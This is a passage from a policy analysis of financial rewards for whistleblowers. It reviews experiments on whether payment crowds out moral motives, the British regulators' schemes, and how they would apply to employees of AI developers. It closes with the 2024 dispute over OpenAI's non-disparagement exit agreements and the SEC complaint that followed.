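Studies of qui tam suits and SEC cases cover only people who came forward, so they miss employees who saw a fraud and kept quiet. Some of those employees may have meant to report it until the offer of money made reporting feel like selling out a colleague. If many people react that way, a reward could reduce reporting, an effect known as crowding out.

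Experiments can test directly whether rewards crowd out conscience. Researchers set up the misconduct, so they know who witnessed it, and randomly choose which witnesses to offer a reward. With enough participants, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in reporting probably comes from the reward. The drawback is that participants in a laboratory don't risk their careers by reporting.

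### Paying people to report

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports an experiment with 471 students in a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some students played members of the public, and the rest formed firms of one manager and two employees. Colleagues first solved puzzles for shared pay, which built up some loyalty. The manager could then double the firm's bonus fund by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each of six members of the public. The employees received half of the fund, so they also gained from the offence.

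Each employee said in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. Some sessions added a $5 reward, which turned the employee's $2.50 loss into a $2.50 profit. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the offence cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| Setting | Would report, no reward | Would report, $5 reward |
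|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, messages | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, messages | 18% | 57% |

In three of the four settings, the reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points. Reporting did not rise when the public knew about its loss but could not send messages. Butler and colleagues suggest that employees may have felt a stronger duty to report when the victims knew what had happened, and that the money displaced some of this motive. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Five of 22 employees in this setting would report without the reward and five of 24 with it. With groups that small, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 25 percentage points to a rise of about 20.

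In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) compared rewards with other ways of getting people to report. Their main experiment had 505 participants in groups of five, and everyone started with €5. One person could change how the money was divided so that they and a second participant each gained €1, a third lost €2 and the other two were unaffected. One of the unaffected participants did not know about the change but could take money from the person responsible if someone reported it. Reporting cost 30 cents. The instructions never used words like "misconduct", so participants had to decide for themselves whether the change was wrong.

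The table shows how many in each position were willing to report.

| Incentive | Gained from the switch | Unaffected | Lost money | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
| Instruction to report, no penalty | 47% | 41% | 76% | 55% |
| €0.50 reward | 44% | 88% | 100% | 77% |
| €2.50 reward | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| €0.50 fine for silence | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| €2.50 fine for silence | 94% | 89% | 100% | 94% |

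Most victims reported without any incentive, so money could add little. A small reward was enough to get most unaffected participants to report. The people who had gained from the switch were the hardest to persuade, and the only ones for whom the size of the reward seemed to matter. An employee who owns shares in the company similarly gains from misconduct that raises the share price.

Fines worked slightly better than rewards, although the financial difference between reporting and staying silent was the same for both. This may be because people mind losing €2.50 more than they enjoy gaining it. But the experimenters always knew who had stayed silent. A regulator that needs whistleblowers usually doesn't know who the witnesses are, so it can rarely fine them. Schmolke and Utikal therefore think rewards are the better tool in such cases. The plain instruction was less effective than money,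 but it raised reporting by 22 points at almost no cost. A company could copy it by writing a duty to report into its code of conduct.

Rewards also increased reporting in two other laboratory experiments that Schmolke and Utikal describe. In Breuer's experiment on tax evasion, larger rewards brought more reports. In Stikeleather's experiment on theft from an employer, people who felt morally obliged to report were more likely to do so without a reward, so offering one increased their reporting less.

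These experiments provide much less evidence about deterrence. In the Santa Barbara experiment, about 8 percent of the 103 managers broke the law. They did so less often when employees could earn a reward, but too few broke the law to rule out chance. Schmolke and Utikal found the opposite. One of 17 people made the switch when there was no incentive to report, and six of 18 did when the reward was €2.50. This difference could also be due to chance, or participants may have reasoned that the switch would bring the group extra money, since the experimenters paid the reward. A real award comes out of what offenders pay, so this reasoning would not apply to a company considering fraud.

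### When money weakens the moral motive

The idea of crowding out is older than the research on whistleblowers. Feldman (2011), in *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations*, reviews the theories behind it. One is that a payment can make people feel controlled, which they dislike. Another is that people paid for a good deed conclude that they did it for the money. Paying blood donors, for example, may turn a gift into a sale. Fines can have a similar effect. When a day-care centre started fining parents for collecting their children late, more of them came late, perhaps because they saw the fine as the price of extra childcare.

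In theory, a reward reduces the incentive to report only if it is worth less to the employee than the moral motive it displaces. In the earlier condition for reporting, *p* × *a* × *S* + *M* > *L*, that motive is *M*, the value the employee places on doing the right thing. If *M* is $200,000 and any offer of money destroys it completely, an award worth $50,000 on average leaves the employee with $150,000 less reason to report than before, while one worth $600,000 leaves them with $400,000 more. The danger is therefore greatest when the moral motive is strong and the expected award is small. Feldman cites evidence that middling payments cause crowding out most often. Schmolke and Utikal expect a drop in reporting mainly when rewards are low, though they saw none even at 50 cents, the smallest reward they tested.

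In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) tested whether rewards crowd out moral motives among working adults. They asked a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to imagine discovering that their employer was committing fraud. The story was the same in every version, but the law either protected whistleblowers from retaliation, offered a high or low reward, imposed a duty to report, or fined people for staying silent. People with a strong moral motive gave similar answers under every law. Those with a weak one were most willing to report when the law offered a high reward or threatened a fine. In some cases, offering money made people less willing to report.

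The survey has the advantage of asking people with real jobs, but none of them had to act on their answers. Respondents also thought they were more likely than other people to report, which cannot be true of most of them. Schmolke and Utikal cite research in which people's stated willingness to report was only weakly related to what they did. Respondents may also have played down the effect of money to avoid looking greedy, which would make crowding out seem more common than it is.

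The best evidence that rewards can backfire comes from a field experiment with real colleagues. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on whether their co-workers turned up for work. Only some could earn money by reporting an absence. Fiorin also varied the consequences employees expected, by showing one group examples of the penalties absentees might face and guaranteeing the other that the government would never see the reports.

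Among employees who knew about the penalties, 15 percent reported an absent colleague without a reward and 10 percent with one. Where the reports could not hurt anyone, the reward doubled reporting from 6 to 12 percent. So the employees wanted the money, but some disliked earning it by getting a colleague punished. Some were also willing to report without a reward when it would do some good, which explains why unpaid reporting was higher when the reports had consequences.

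The employees in Fiorin's study reported individual co-workers, who had much to lose from a penalty. Someone who reports a company for hiding a safety problem may feel differently, since the penalty falls mainly on the company and its shareholders. But a report can also end the careers of the manager and teammates who worked on the project. Money is probably more likely to crowd out conscience when the whistleblower can picture who will suffer.

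A reward scheme might also discourage reports of misconduct that it doesn't cover. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which auditors, accountants and others read about a fraud, and concludes that financial rewards can discourage reporting in certain contexts. The researchers were concerned about minimum thresholds, such as the SEC's $1 million. Without a scheme, an employee who discovers a $300,000 fraud might report it as a matter of conscience. Once the government offers money only for large frauds, the same employee may think about the reward instead and be less inclined to report because there isn't one.

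Feldman suggests that uncertainty about the legal outcome could reduce crowding out. In related experiments that Feldman ran with the legal scholar Doron Teichman, people were less likely to regard a legal payment as the price of an act if the payment was uncertain or came afterwards. Those experiments concerned payments for causing harm, so they are only indirect evidence about rewards. If the same applies to whistleblowers, an uncertain award compensates them poorly but also weakens their moral motive for reporting less than a certain one would.

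### How paid whistleblowers look to other people

Another common objection to rewards is that people will see a paid whistleblower as a greedy snitch. A visible payment could deter employees who expect this, even if their own sense of duty is unchanged. Butler and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test this. Everyone, including the public, knew about the reward, but contrary to the researchers' prediction, it strongly increased reporting in both settings where the public could pass judgment.

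The public showed no sign of holding the money against whistleblowers either. When members of the public knew about their loss, 39 percent sent a smiling face if there was no reward, and 63 percent did if there was one. Nobody sent a frowning face to a whistleblower who could receive a reward. Each of these figures comes from about 20 people, and some may have been expressing their mood rather than judging the whistleblower. Butler and colleagues think the public may take a reward as a sign that the authorities approve of reporting.

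The messages measured approval, but a whistleblower also needs to be believed. Everyone in the experiment knew that the manager was guilty. In a real case, the company's lawyers can tell a jury that a witness who might receive a $10 million award has a reason to exaggerate. A loss of credibility lowers *p*, the chance that a report succeeds, however strongly the employee feels. This is separate from crowding out, which lowers *M* and may stop the employee from reporting at all. Documents help with credibility, because an internal email is equally convincing whether or not the person who supplied it wants an award.

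### False reports

Neither of the two main laboratory experiments can show whether rewards encourage lying, because participants could only report things that had really happened. They also received the reward for reporting alone, whereas an SEC award depends on a successful case.

In an invented example, a successful tip earns $1 million, and an honest tip has a 20 percent chance of success while a fabricated one has a 1 percent chance. The honest tip is worth $200,000 on average and the fabricated one $10,000, so someone with little to lose might still fabricate one. If false reports carry a $100,000 penalty and the authority catches half of the fabrications, the average penalty for a fabrication is $50,000, and lying loses money on average. If the authority also wrongly penalises 2 percent of honest whistleblowers, the penalty costs them only $2,000 on average, but the risk may frighten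 people who are already nervous about reporting.

None of these experiments combined a reward with a penalty for lying, so the case for such penalties still depends mainly on theory. The experimental evidence is better on legal protection, which can also tempt people to make false reports. An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work might accuse the employer of fraud to become harder to dismiss.

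The experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, introduced in the first section, allowed for such false reports. An early version of the study compared two kinds of law. A belief-based law typically protects employees who had reason to think that their employer had broken the rules, while a fact-based law requires stronger evidence. The fact-based law led to better reporting and more deterrence. This suggests that an evidence requirement can help contain false reports, but also shifts risk onto honest employees who have seen only part of what happened.

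American securities law protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe what they report, but pays an award only if the case succeeds. That seems sensible, since someone who makes an honest mistake should not lose their job but does not deserve a large payment either.

In the 2020 version of their study, Mechtenberg and colleagues concluded that unfounded claims and less informative reports only partly explained why protecting whistleblowers failed to improve detection and deterrence. Reward schemes could face a similar problem if they attract more reports than investigators can use.

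Protection may also damage working relationships. In the experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025), managers could embezzle money from a third party while an employee watched, and the employee could trigger an investigation. The two then played a trust game, in which players can earn more by relying on each other but risk being let down. The experiment varied whether whistleblowers had immunity and anonymity. In an earlier version of the paper, Wallmeier (2023) concluded that protection could deter wrongdoing but also harm cooperation. Cooperation matters in research teams, where people need to discuss half-formed concerns openly, although a team that cooperates well is not a success if it hides a serious problem.

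### From a few dollars to a career

The reporting rates in these experiments are almost useless for estimating how many employees would report their employer. Schmolke and Utikal's larger reward was more than eight times the cost of reporting, and there was no risk of a failed investigation. The equivalent for the employee in the running example, whose expected loss is $600,000, would be a guaranteed payment of $5 million. At a 5 percent chance of success, an award would have to be $100 million to be worth that much on average, and few whistleblowers can expect anything close to that.

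Laboratory experiments also leave out most of what makes reporting hard. Participants were anonymous, had known their colleagues for an hour at most and never had to look for another job. Butler and colleagues' team-building exercises produced some loyalty, but much less than several years of working together would. Fiorin's study, which found the clearest case of a reward backfiring, involved real co-workers facing real penalties, and this is a reason for caution about the laboratory results.

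Still, some of the findings probably carry over. Rewards had the most effect on people who had little other reason to report, both in Schmolke and Utikal's laboratory experiment and in Feldman and Lobel's survey. The pattern has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, and it is consistent with the accounts of the pharmaceutical relators who denied that money had motivated them.

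Large awards should be less likely than small ones to reduce reporting, because they can outweigh a loss of moral motivation. Dey and colleagues found that more people sued after court rulings raised the potential payoff, which is consistent with this. But those rulings increased rewards that already existed, so the finding cannot show how many people the existence of a reward had already put off. That would be hard to measure in any study of an established scheme.

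The likely effect of a reward on an employee of an AI developer depends on the misconduct. Someone with valuable shares who learns that the company has misled investors may feel little moral urge to report and have a strong financial reason to keep quiet. A large reward could make that person considerably more likely to report. A researcher who believes that the company is hiding a danger to the public probably has a much stronger moral motive, so money would add less motivation and might even discourage them from reporting, especially if the expected award is small.

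Reward schemes can reduce this risk by letting people refuse the money or give it away. Nobody has to claim an SEC award, for example. Kelly, Lennard and Tian studied rewards that benefit others instead of the whistleblower. People were more likely to report with these rewards than with none, and no less likely than with cash. There was weak evidence that the rewards worked by making reporting seem more moral, which cash did not. A company could use such rewards in its own reporting system, where the employee may have less to lose. But they would not replace the income of someone who loses a job after going to a regulator.

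## Britain: rewards rejected in 2014 and adopted for tax in 2025

In 2014 Britain's two main financial regulators advised against paying whistleblowers. In 2025 the country's tax authority began offering them up to 30 percent of the tax it recovers. The 2014 advice contains most of the standard objections to reward schemes, and researchers have since had time to test some of them.

After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission on banking standards asked for research into how rewards worked in the United States. Two regulators replied in July 2014 with a short note called *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices the conduct of financial firms, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

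### What the regulators studied

Officials from both regulators travelled to the United States in autumn 2013. They met the SEC, the CFTC, the Justice Department, a whistleblower support group, and lawyers for both whistleblowers and companies. The FCA also lent a member of staff to the SEC to study its scheme. In Britain, the regulators consulted the British Bankers' Association and groups representing whistleblowers, all of which opposed rewards.

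The FCA and PRA concluded that rewards were unlikely to bring them more or better information. Their main evidence was that none of the American agencies had seen a significant increase in the number or quality of reports. However, the SEC's scheme was only about three years old when the regulators visited and had paid a handful of people, so few American employees could have known a recipient. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revisiting Old Arguments Against Whistleblower Awards as UK Reconsiders Their Implementation* (2024) makes the same point about timing.

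The regulators also wrote that there was no empirical evidence that rewards worked in financial services. That was defensible if read narrowly, but they had little evidence that rewards failed either, and their note does not mention the comparison of health care with other industries that Dyck and colleagues had already published.

The number of whistleblowing cases at the FCA rose by 55 percent in 2012 and 42 percent in 2013, and the agency expected about 1,200 in 2014, nearly three times as many as in 2011. Many people were evidently willing to report without payment, though the figures cannot show whether they were the people who knew most.

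The regulators planned to make firms set up proper reporting channels and hold a senior manager responsible for them, rather than introduce rewards. Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, defended this approach four years later in a letter to two campaigners for rewards. He argued that views on rewards reflect local norms, and that the size of the resulting fines is the wrong way to judge rules meant to help employees speak up (Woods, 2018, *Bank of England Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers Report*).

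The note also started a line of research. In *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes*, Nyreröd recalls that the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo was furious about the note and asked for help with a reply. In that reply, *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (2021), Nyreröd and Spagnolo argue that even important institutions had made claims with no empirical backing. Whistleblower Network News quotes them calling such claims "at best problematic and at worst incorrect". They reply in more detail in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (2021). Both openly support rewards, and their replies are better on some points than on others.

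### Few winners and high fees

The regulators objected that American rewards "provide nothing for the vast majority of whistleblowers". They were right. In 2025 the SEC received 27,000 tips and rewarded 48 people. The share rewarded might have been even smaller in Britain, where less than 1 percent of the regulators' 1,200 whistleblowing cases a year, or fewer than 12, ended in a financial penalty. In most of the others, the regulators supervised the firm more closely or asked it to change something.

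But a reward scheme can uncover a lot of wrongdoing even if it pays few people. Legal protection, which the regulators preferred, also helps only a minority of those who need it. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite a review of whistleblower laws in 37 countries in which employees won 21 percent of the retaliation cases decided on their merits (80 of 378). A country can also offer both rewards and protection, as the United States does.

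The 1 percent figure remains a serious problem for a scheme that pays a share of penalties. If a regulator responds to most tips with closer supervision, those tips produce no penalty to share, however useful they are.

The regulators also complained that rewards generated large legal fees and were complex and costly to administer. But the lawyers who earn those fees advertise the schemes and turn away weak cases. Nyreröd and Spagnolo think this work may be a central reason the schemes succeed, and they warn that countries without America's litigation culture need to allow for its absence. Britain's difficulty may therefore be a shortage of such lawyers.

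Nyreröd and Spagnolo roughly estimate that the average claim to the SEC brings in about $60,500 in sanctions and costs about $2,300 to process. Even if the SEC would have collected 90 percent of that money anyway, the remaining $6,000 or so exceeds the cost. Their figures for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, are about $30,700 and $590. A few huge cases account for much of the money, so the averages are a poor guide to a typical claim, but the proceeds still appear to exceed the cost of processing all claims, including weak ones.

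### Internal channels and false reports

The FCA and PRA feared that rewards would draw employees away from the internal channels they were asking firms to build. Dey and colleagues later found no such shift in qui tam suits. The objection also holds only if internal channels work. Nyreröd and Spagnolo point to Wells Fargo, an American bank whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank received 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming its incentive plans. It missed chances to act from 2010 onwards, and the scandal became widely known only in 2016. A company has more reason to take a complaint seriously if the employee could earn money by reporting it outside the company.

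Another fear was that rewards would attract malicious reports, or "opportunists and uninformed parties" passing on rumours. A malicious report can ruin an innocent person's reputation, while an uninformed one mostly wastes investigators' time. Nyreröd and Spagnolo find little to no evidence that fabrication is common, and note that perjury and defamation laws already punish it. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because an agency that drops a bad tip rarely finds out whether the sender was lying or mistaken.

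Uninformed reports are common, as the large number of tips to the SEC shows, and a smaller British regulator might struggle to sort through them.

### Provoking the offence

The regulators also worried about entrapment. A trader might draw others into an insider-dealing conspiracy, report them and collect the reward.

Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, explains why staging an offence usually loses money. Suppose a group stages a violation and one member reports it. If the penalty is $10 million and the award is 10 to 30 percent of that, the group gets back $1 million to $3 million and loses at least $7 million. Whenever the award is less than the full penalty, the group loses the difference.

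An employee who tricks an employer into the same violation, however, could gain $1 million to $3 million while the employer pays the $10 million penalty. Grunewald considers this extremely unlikely and knows of no examples from other successful reward schemes.

However, the FCA and PRA had described this kind of case, because the trapped traders would face punishment. A better answer to their worry is to refuse payment to anyone who set up the offence. The SEC and the new British tax scheme both have similar rules. These rules work only if investigators learn who set up the offence, but the people who were trapped have a strong reason to tell them.

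It would be harder to catch an employee who sees an offence coming and lets it happen, because they have planned nothing and can truthfully report what others did.

### Paid witnesses and British norms

A court may doubt a witness who stands to gain from a conviction. This objection matters more in criminal cases than in the SEC's civil cases, because a criminal jury has to be sure of guilt. The simplest solution is not to call the paid person as a witness and to rely on the documents they helped investigators find. For cartels, in which companies secretly agree not to compete, Nyreröd and Spagnolo suggest paying the first person to report and offering a second participant only immunity or a lighter punishment, so that the second can testify without having been paid.

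Courts already hear from criminals who testify in return for a lighter sentence, which is also a powerful incentive. But some cases depend on what one person heard in a meeting, and a reward could seriously damage those cases.

The regulators also thought that paying millions to well-off people for doing their duty would depart from British norms. A reward might have to be that large because an insider in finance would expect to lose a lucrative career. David Green, then director of the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, reportedly suggested in 2018 that rewarding whistleblowers "just isn't British". Nyreröd replies that Britain rewarded informers from the 8th century until 1951.

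The regulators' own estimate of what an insider stands to lose also supports rewards. If making up for a lost career takes millions, many insiders who are offered nothing will stay silent.

### The cartel scheme

Britain was already paying some informants when the FCA and PRA wrote their note. Competition Policy International's *UK* (2017) dates the scheme for reporting cartels to 2008. The regulators knew about it but saw it as payment for covert informants, whom they considered very different from whistleblowers. An employee who secretly hands over evidence of price-fixing could reasonably be called either a covert informant or a whistleblower.

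The scheme, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) now runs, originally paid up to £100,000. The CMA's chair called that limit "far too low" in 2019 and doubted that it would cover even the loss of a job. In 2023 the CMA raised the maximum to £250,000, as it announced in *Blowing the whistle on cartels*.

Under the CMA's *Rewards for information about cartels* (2014), the agency decides whether to pay and how much, based on what the information achieved, the harm it helped to stop, and the informant's effort and risk. It will not negotiate, and it pays only when the investigation ends. It normally uses the information only as intelligence, so the informant rarely has to testify and the employer should never find out.

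That secrecy may be worth more to an informant than the money. The CMA fined two makers of furniture parts £2.8 million after an informant's tip. Today's maximum reward would be about 9 percent of that fine, close to the bottom of the SEC's range, but only 0.25 percent of a £100 million fine. A fixed maximum therefore does least to encourage reports of the largest cartels, where an insider may have the most to lose.

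### The Serious Fraud Office changes its mind

Nick Ephgrave, a later director of the SFO, campaigned for rewards. According to TLT's *Adopting a system of financial rewards for whistleblowers in the UK*, he said that an average SFO case contains five million documents and that an insider can show investigators where to look. He also said that Britain was losing intelligence to other countries, especially the United States. According to the National Whistleblower Center, more than 700 British whistleblowers have used the American system since 2012.

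Law Gazette reports that just over 10 percent of the 1,450 referrals the SFO received in a year came from whistleblowers. The agency's aims for 2025–26 included making progress on whistleblower rewards, according to Pinsent Masons' *Whistleblower incentives scheme part of SFO business plan*.

On 12 October 2026 the government opened a consultation, *Whistleblowing*, on the legal framework and on an SFO reward scheme for people who report economic crimes. The plan would pay for information that leads to a corporate conviction, according to *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes* (Hodge, 2026).

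If the final scheme requires a conviction, whistleblowers will be less likely to receive a reward than at the SEC, which can win a civil case on weaker evidence. Companies can also settle with the SFO without a conviction, so how the scheme treats settlements will matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to report.

Lawyers disagree about the plan. Some warned of "moral hazard" (Ward-Brennan, 2026), while others called rewards "inevitable" (Hodge, *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers*, 2026). Law360's *Whistleblower Plan Looms Over Search For Next SFO Chief* reports that the reforms will need the full backing of the next SFO director.

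### Paying for tax tips

The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has gone furthest in adopting rewards. It had long paid informants small sums at its discretion. MoneyWeek's *HMRC rewarded tax informants with £850,000 as record fraud tip-offs sent* reports 164,670 tip-offs in the 2024–25 tax year and payments totalling £852,438, an average of about £5 per tip.

In November 2025 HMRC launched the Strengthened Reward Scheme, which follows the American IRS model. According to *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, HMRC offers 15 to 30 percent of the tax collected, excluding penalties and interest, if the information leads to the collection of at least £1.5 million. If HMRC collects £10 million in tax and £4 million in penalties and interest, the reward is £1.5 million to £3 million. A reward at the threshold would be £225,000 to £450,000, at least a quarter of the total HMRC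 paid informants in 2024–25. The guidance gives no upper limit.

HMRC does not pay:

- civil servants and government contractors who got the information while in that work
- the taxpayer involved, or anyone who planned and started the scheme
- people whose information HMRC may already have or could have found through routine checks
- people whom the law requires to disclose the information, or to keep it secret
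- people who report anonymously, act for somebody else or got the information from an ineligible person
- anyone whose reward might help to fund illegal activity

Several of these exclusions deal with objections from 2014. HMRC will not reward people for doing what the law already requires or for setting up the offence. But the rule on legal duties could exclude valuable informants. In *New support materials for Strengthened Reward Scheme for informants*, HMRC encourages accountants and lawyers to come forward. Many of them have legal duties to report suspicions or to protect clients' secrets, so they would need to check their legal position before counting on a reward.

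Informants who want a reward must give HMRC their contact details and cannot report anonymously through a lawyer, as SEC whistleblowers can. HMRC promises confidentiality but instructs informants not to tell anyone they are making a report. An employee can still raise the underlying problem at work, but HMRC offers no credit for this in its guidance.

The biggest weakness is that HMRC, unlike the SEC, can refuse to pay an informant who meets all its conditions. Nyreröd and Spagnolo warn that people might be unwilling to risk their financial security on an official's goodwill, and that lawyers might avoid such cases. For the employee in the running example, with the same figures in pounds, the break-even sum is £60 million. If the employee believes HMRC pays only two out of three informants who meet its conditions, the break-even sum rises to £90 million.

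The scheme could still become large. According to IFA Magazine's *Pinsent Masons*, more than 1,200 tax investigations in one year collected enough tax to qualify for a reward. If an eligible informant had prompted each one, HMRC could have owed at least £270 million. Actual rewards will be much lower because HMRC starts many investigations without an informant.

As of early December 2026, HMRC does not appear to have announced any rewards under the new scheme. This does not mean the scheme has failed, because HMRC pays only after collecting the tax, which it warns can take years. In October 2026 the IRS announced that it had helped set up the scheme, and both agencies encouraged more people to report, according to *IRS Says It Helped Set Up UK Whistleblower Reward Scheme* (2026). It will take several years of payments to show whether larger rewards bring in better information.

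### The financial regulators and AI developers

The FCA and PRA do not appear to have withdrawn their 2014 advice, and neither is among the bodies that issued the October 2026 consultation. Mondaq's *Rewarding whistleblowers will only be effective as part of a wider package* reports that the FCA was considering its position. *Reframing the UK Debate on Financial Crime Whistleblower Rewards*, from the British security think tank RUSI, calls the FCA's case against rewards "pretty thin" in light of newer research. That is a fair judgment of the evidence on detection, but the regulators would still have to work out how to reward tips that lead to closer supervision instead of a fine.

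| Authority | What it covers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Cartels | Up to £250,000, at its discretion |
| HMRC | Serious tax avoidance and evasion | 15–30% of tax collected, at its discretion |
| SFO | Economic crime | Scheme proposed in October 2026 |
| FCA and PRA | Misconduct and unsafe practices in finance | None |

An employee of Google DeepMind, the London-based AI developer, could therefore earn a British reward only for reporting certain financial or commercial offences. HMRC could pay for evidence that the company had avoided or evaded tax, but only if HMRC then collected at least £1.5 million. The CMA could pay for evidence that the company had secretly agreed with a rival to fix prices. The SFO's scheme might eventually cover fraud or bribery.

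None of these schemes would pay an employee for revealing that a developer had hidden dangerous test results or ignored its own safety rules, unless the conduct also involved an offence the schemes cover. Under the cartel scheme, an employee might conceivably earn a reward for exposing a secret pact between developers to hold back a powerful model, even if the developers made the pact for safety reasons, because the CMA's definition of a cartel includes agreements between businesses to limit supply.

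A DeepMind researcher who reported a danger might have a claim under the Public Interest Disclosure Act, Britain's main whistleblower protection law, if the company retaliated. An employment tribunal can award unlimited compensation, but only for the harm the employee has suffered, so it gives a researcher with valuable shares no financial reason to speak up.

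## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 complaint to the SEC

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements created the opposite incentive to a reward programme, because former employees stood to lose money if they spoke out. The company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

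Employees who signed also promised to keep the agreement secret, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them. Anyone who broke the terms could owe OpenAI for all the resulting damage. Gizmodo reports that some people had only a week to decide whether to sign.

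The post says over 500 people may have signed. That figure is rough because it comes from an incomplete list of former staff, and several people the post originally named had never signed. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought the post interpreted one clause too broadly. The clause barred people from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others. Hilton understood this as a ban on stealing business, not on everything that might harm the company. The agreement's separate ban on disparaging statements applied under either interpretation.

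### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on forecasting and governance, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, puts the equity he risked at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He explained on the forum LessWrong that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

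No authority was offering Kokotajlo an award, so only his own motives could outweigh the loss. If he expected to lose all the equity, then in the break-even model he valued his freedom to speak at $2 million or more, at least ten times the value that the employee in the earlier example placed on doing the right thing. Most of his former colleagues apparently signed, so a system that depends on people like Kokotajlo will receive few reports from insiders.

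He did not have to pay in the end. On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. In his apology, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman wrote that he "did not know this was happening".

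Vox then obtained company documents with provisions for taking back equity. Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had reportedly signed some of them. The signatures make Altman's account harder to believe, although people do sign documents without reading every clause. In a declaration for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about what he had known (Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2025)). The lawsuit did not settle whether Altman had lied, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

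On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and to release former employees from it unless the clause was mutual. Kwon apologised for the distress the agreements had caused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

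The release left some people unsure which obligations still applied. OpenAI told some former employees that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, and told others only that it was releasing them from particular clauses. One person wanted to announce the news but noticed that the secrecy clause might still apply, and wrote to the company for permission. Former employees were also still bound by the confidentiality agreements they had signed on joining, so Kokotajlo could call OpenAI reckless but not publish the internal evidence for it.

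Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce existing ones.

### From an open letter to a legal complaint

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The group argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

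The signatories asked AI developers to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against critics, set up anonymous reporting processes, support a culture of open criticism and refrain from retaliating against employees who shared confidential information about risks. These four principles did not include paying whistleblowers.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns that it had opened in April. A hotline can help someone who trusts the company to act on a report, but the signatories wanted to be able to warn people outside the company.

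Whistleblowers also filed a formal complaint with the SEC in June. Their lawyer Stephen Kohn, who later made the media-first argument described above, followed it with a letter to the agency's chairman on 1 July. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made the letter public less than two weeks later. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes the letter's description of the clients as "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, so their number is unknown.

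The complaint covered OpenAI's employment and severance contracts as well as its exit agreements. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

- **No exception for the SEC.** The non-disparagement clauses did not exempt reports of securities violations to the agency.
- **Prior consent.** Employees needed the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Anyone who followed this term would have had to notify OpenAI that they planned to contact a regulator.
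- **Secrecy about the agreement.** Employees had to keep the contract confidential, even though the contract itself was evidence of a violation.
- **Waiver of awards.** Employees gave up compensation that Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers.

The alleged waiver would have undermined the SEC's reward scheme, because employees who believed they had signed away their right to an award would have had no financial incentive to risk reporting.

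Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, make the company tell past and present staff about their rights, and fine it for every improper agreement. If there were 500 improper agreements, a fine of just over $2,000 for each would bring the total above $1 million, the threshold for whistleblower awards.

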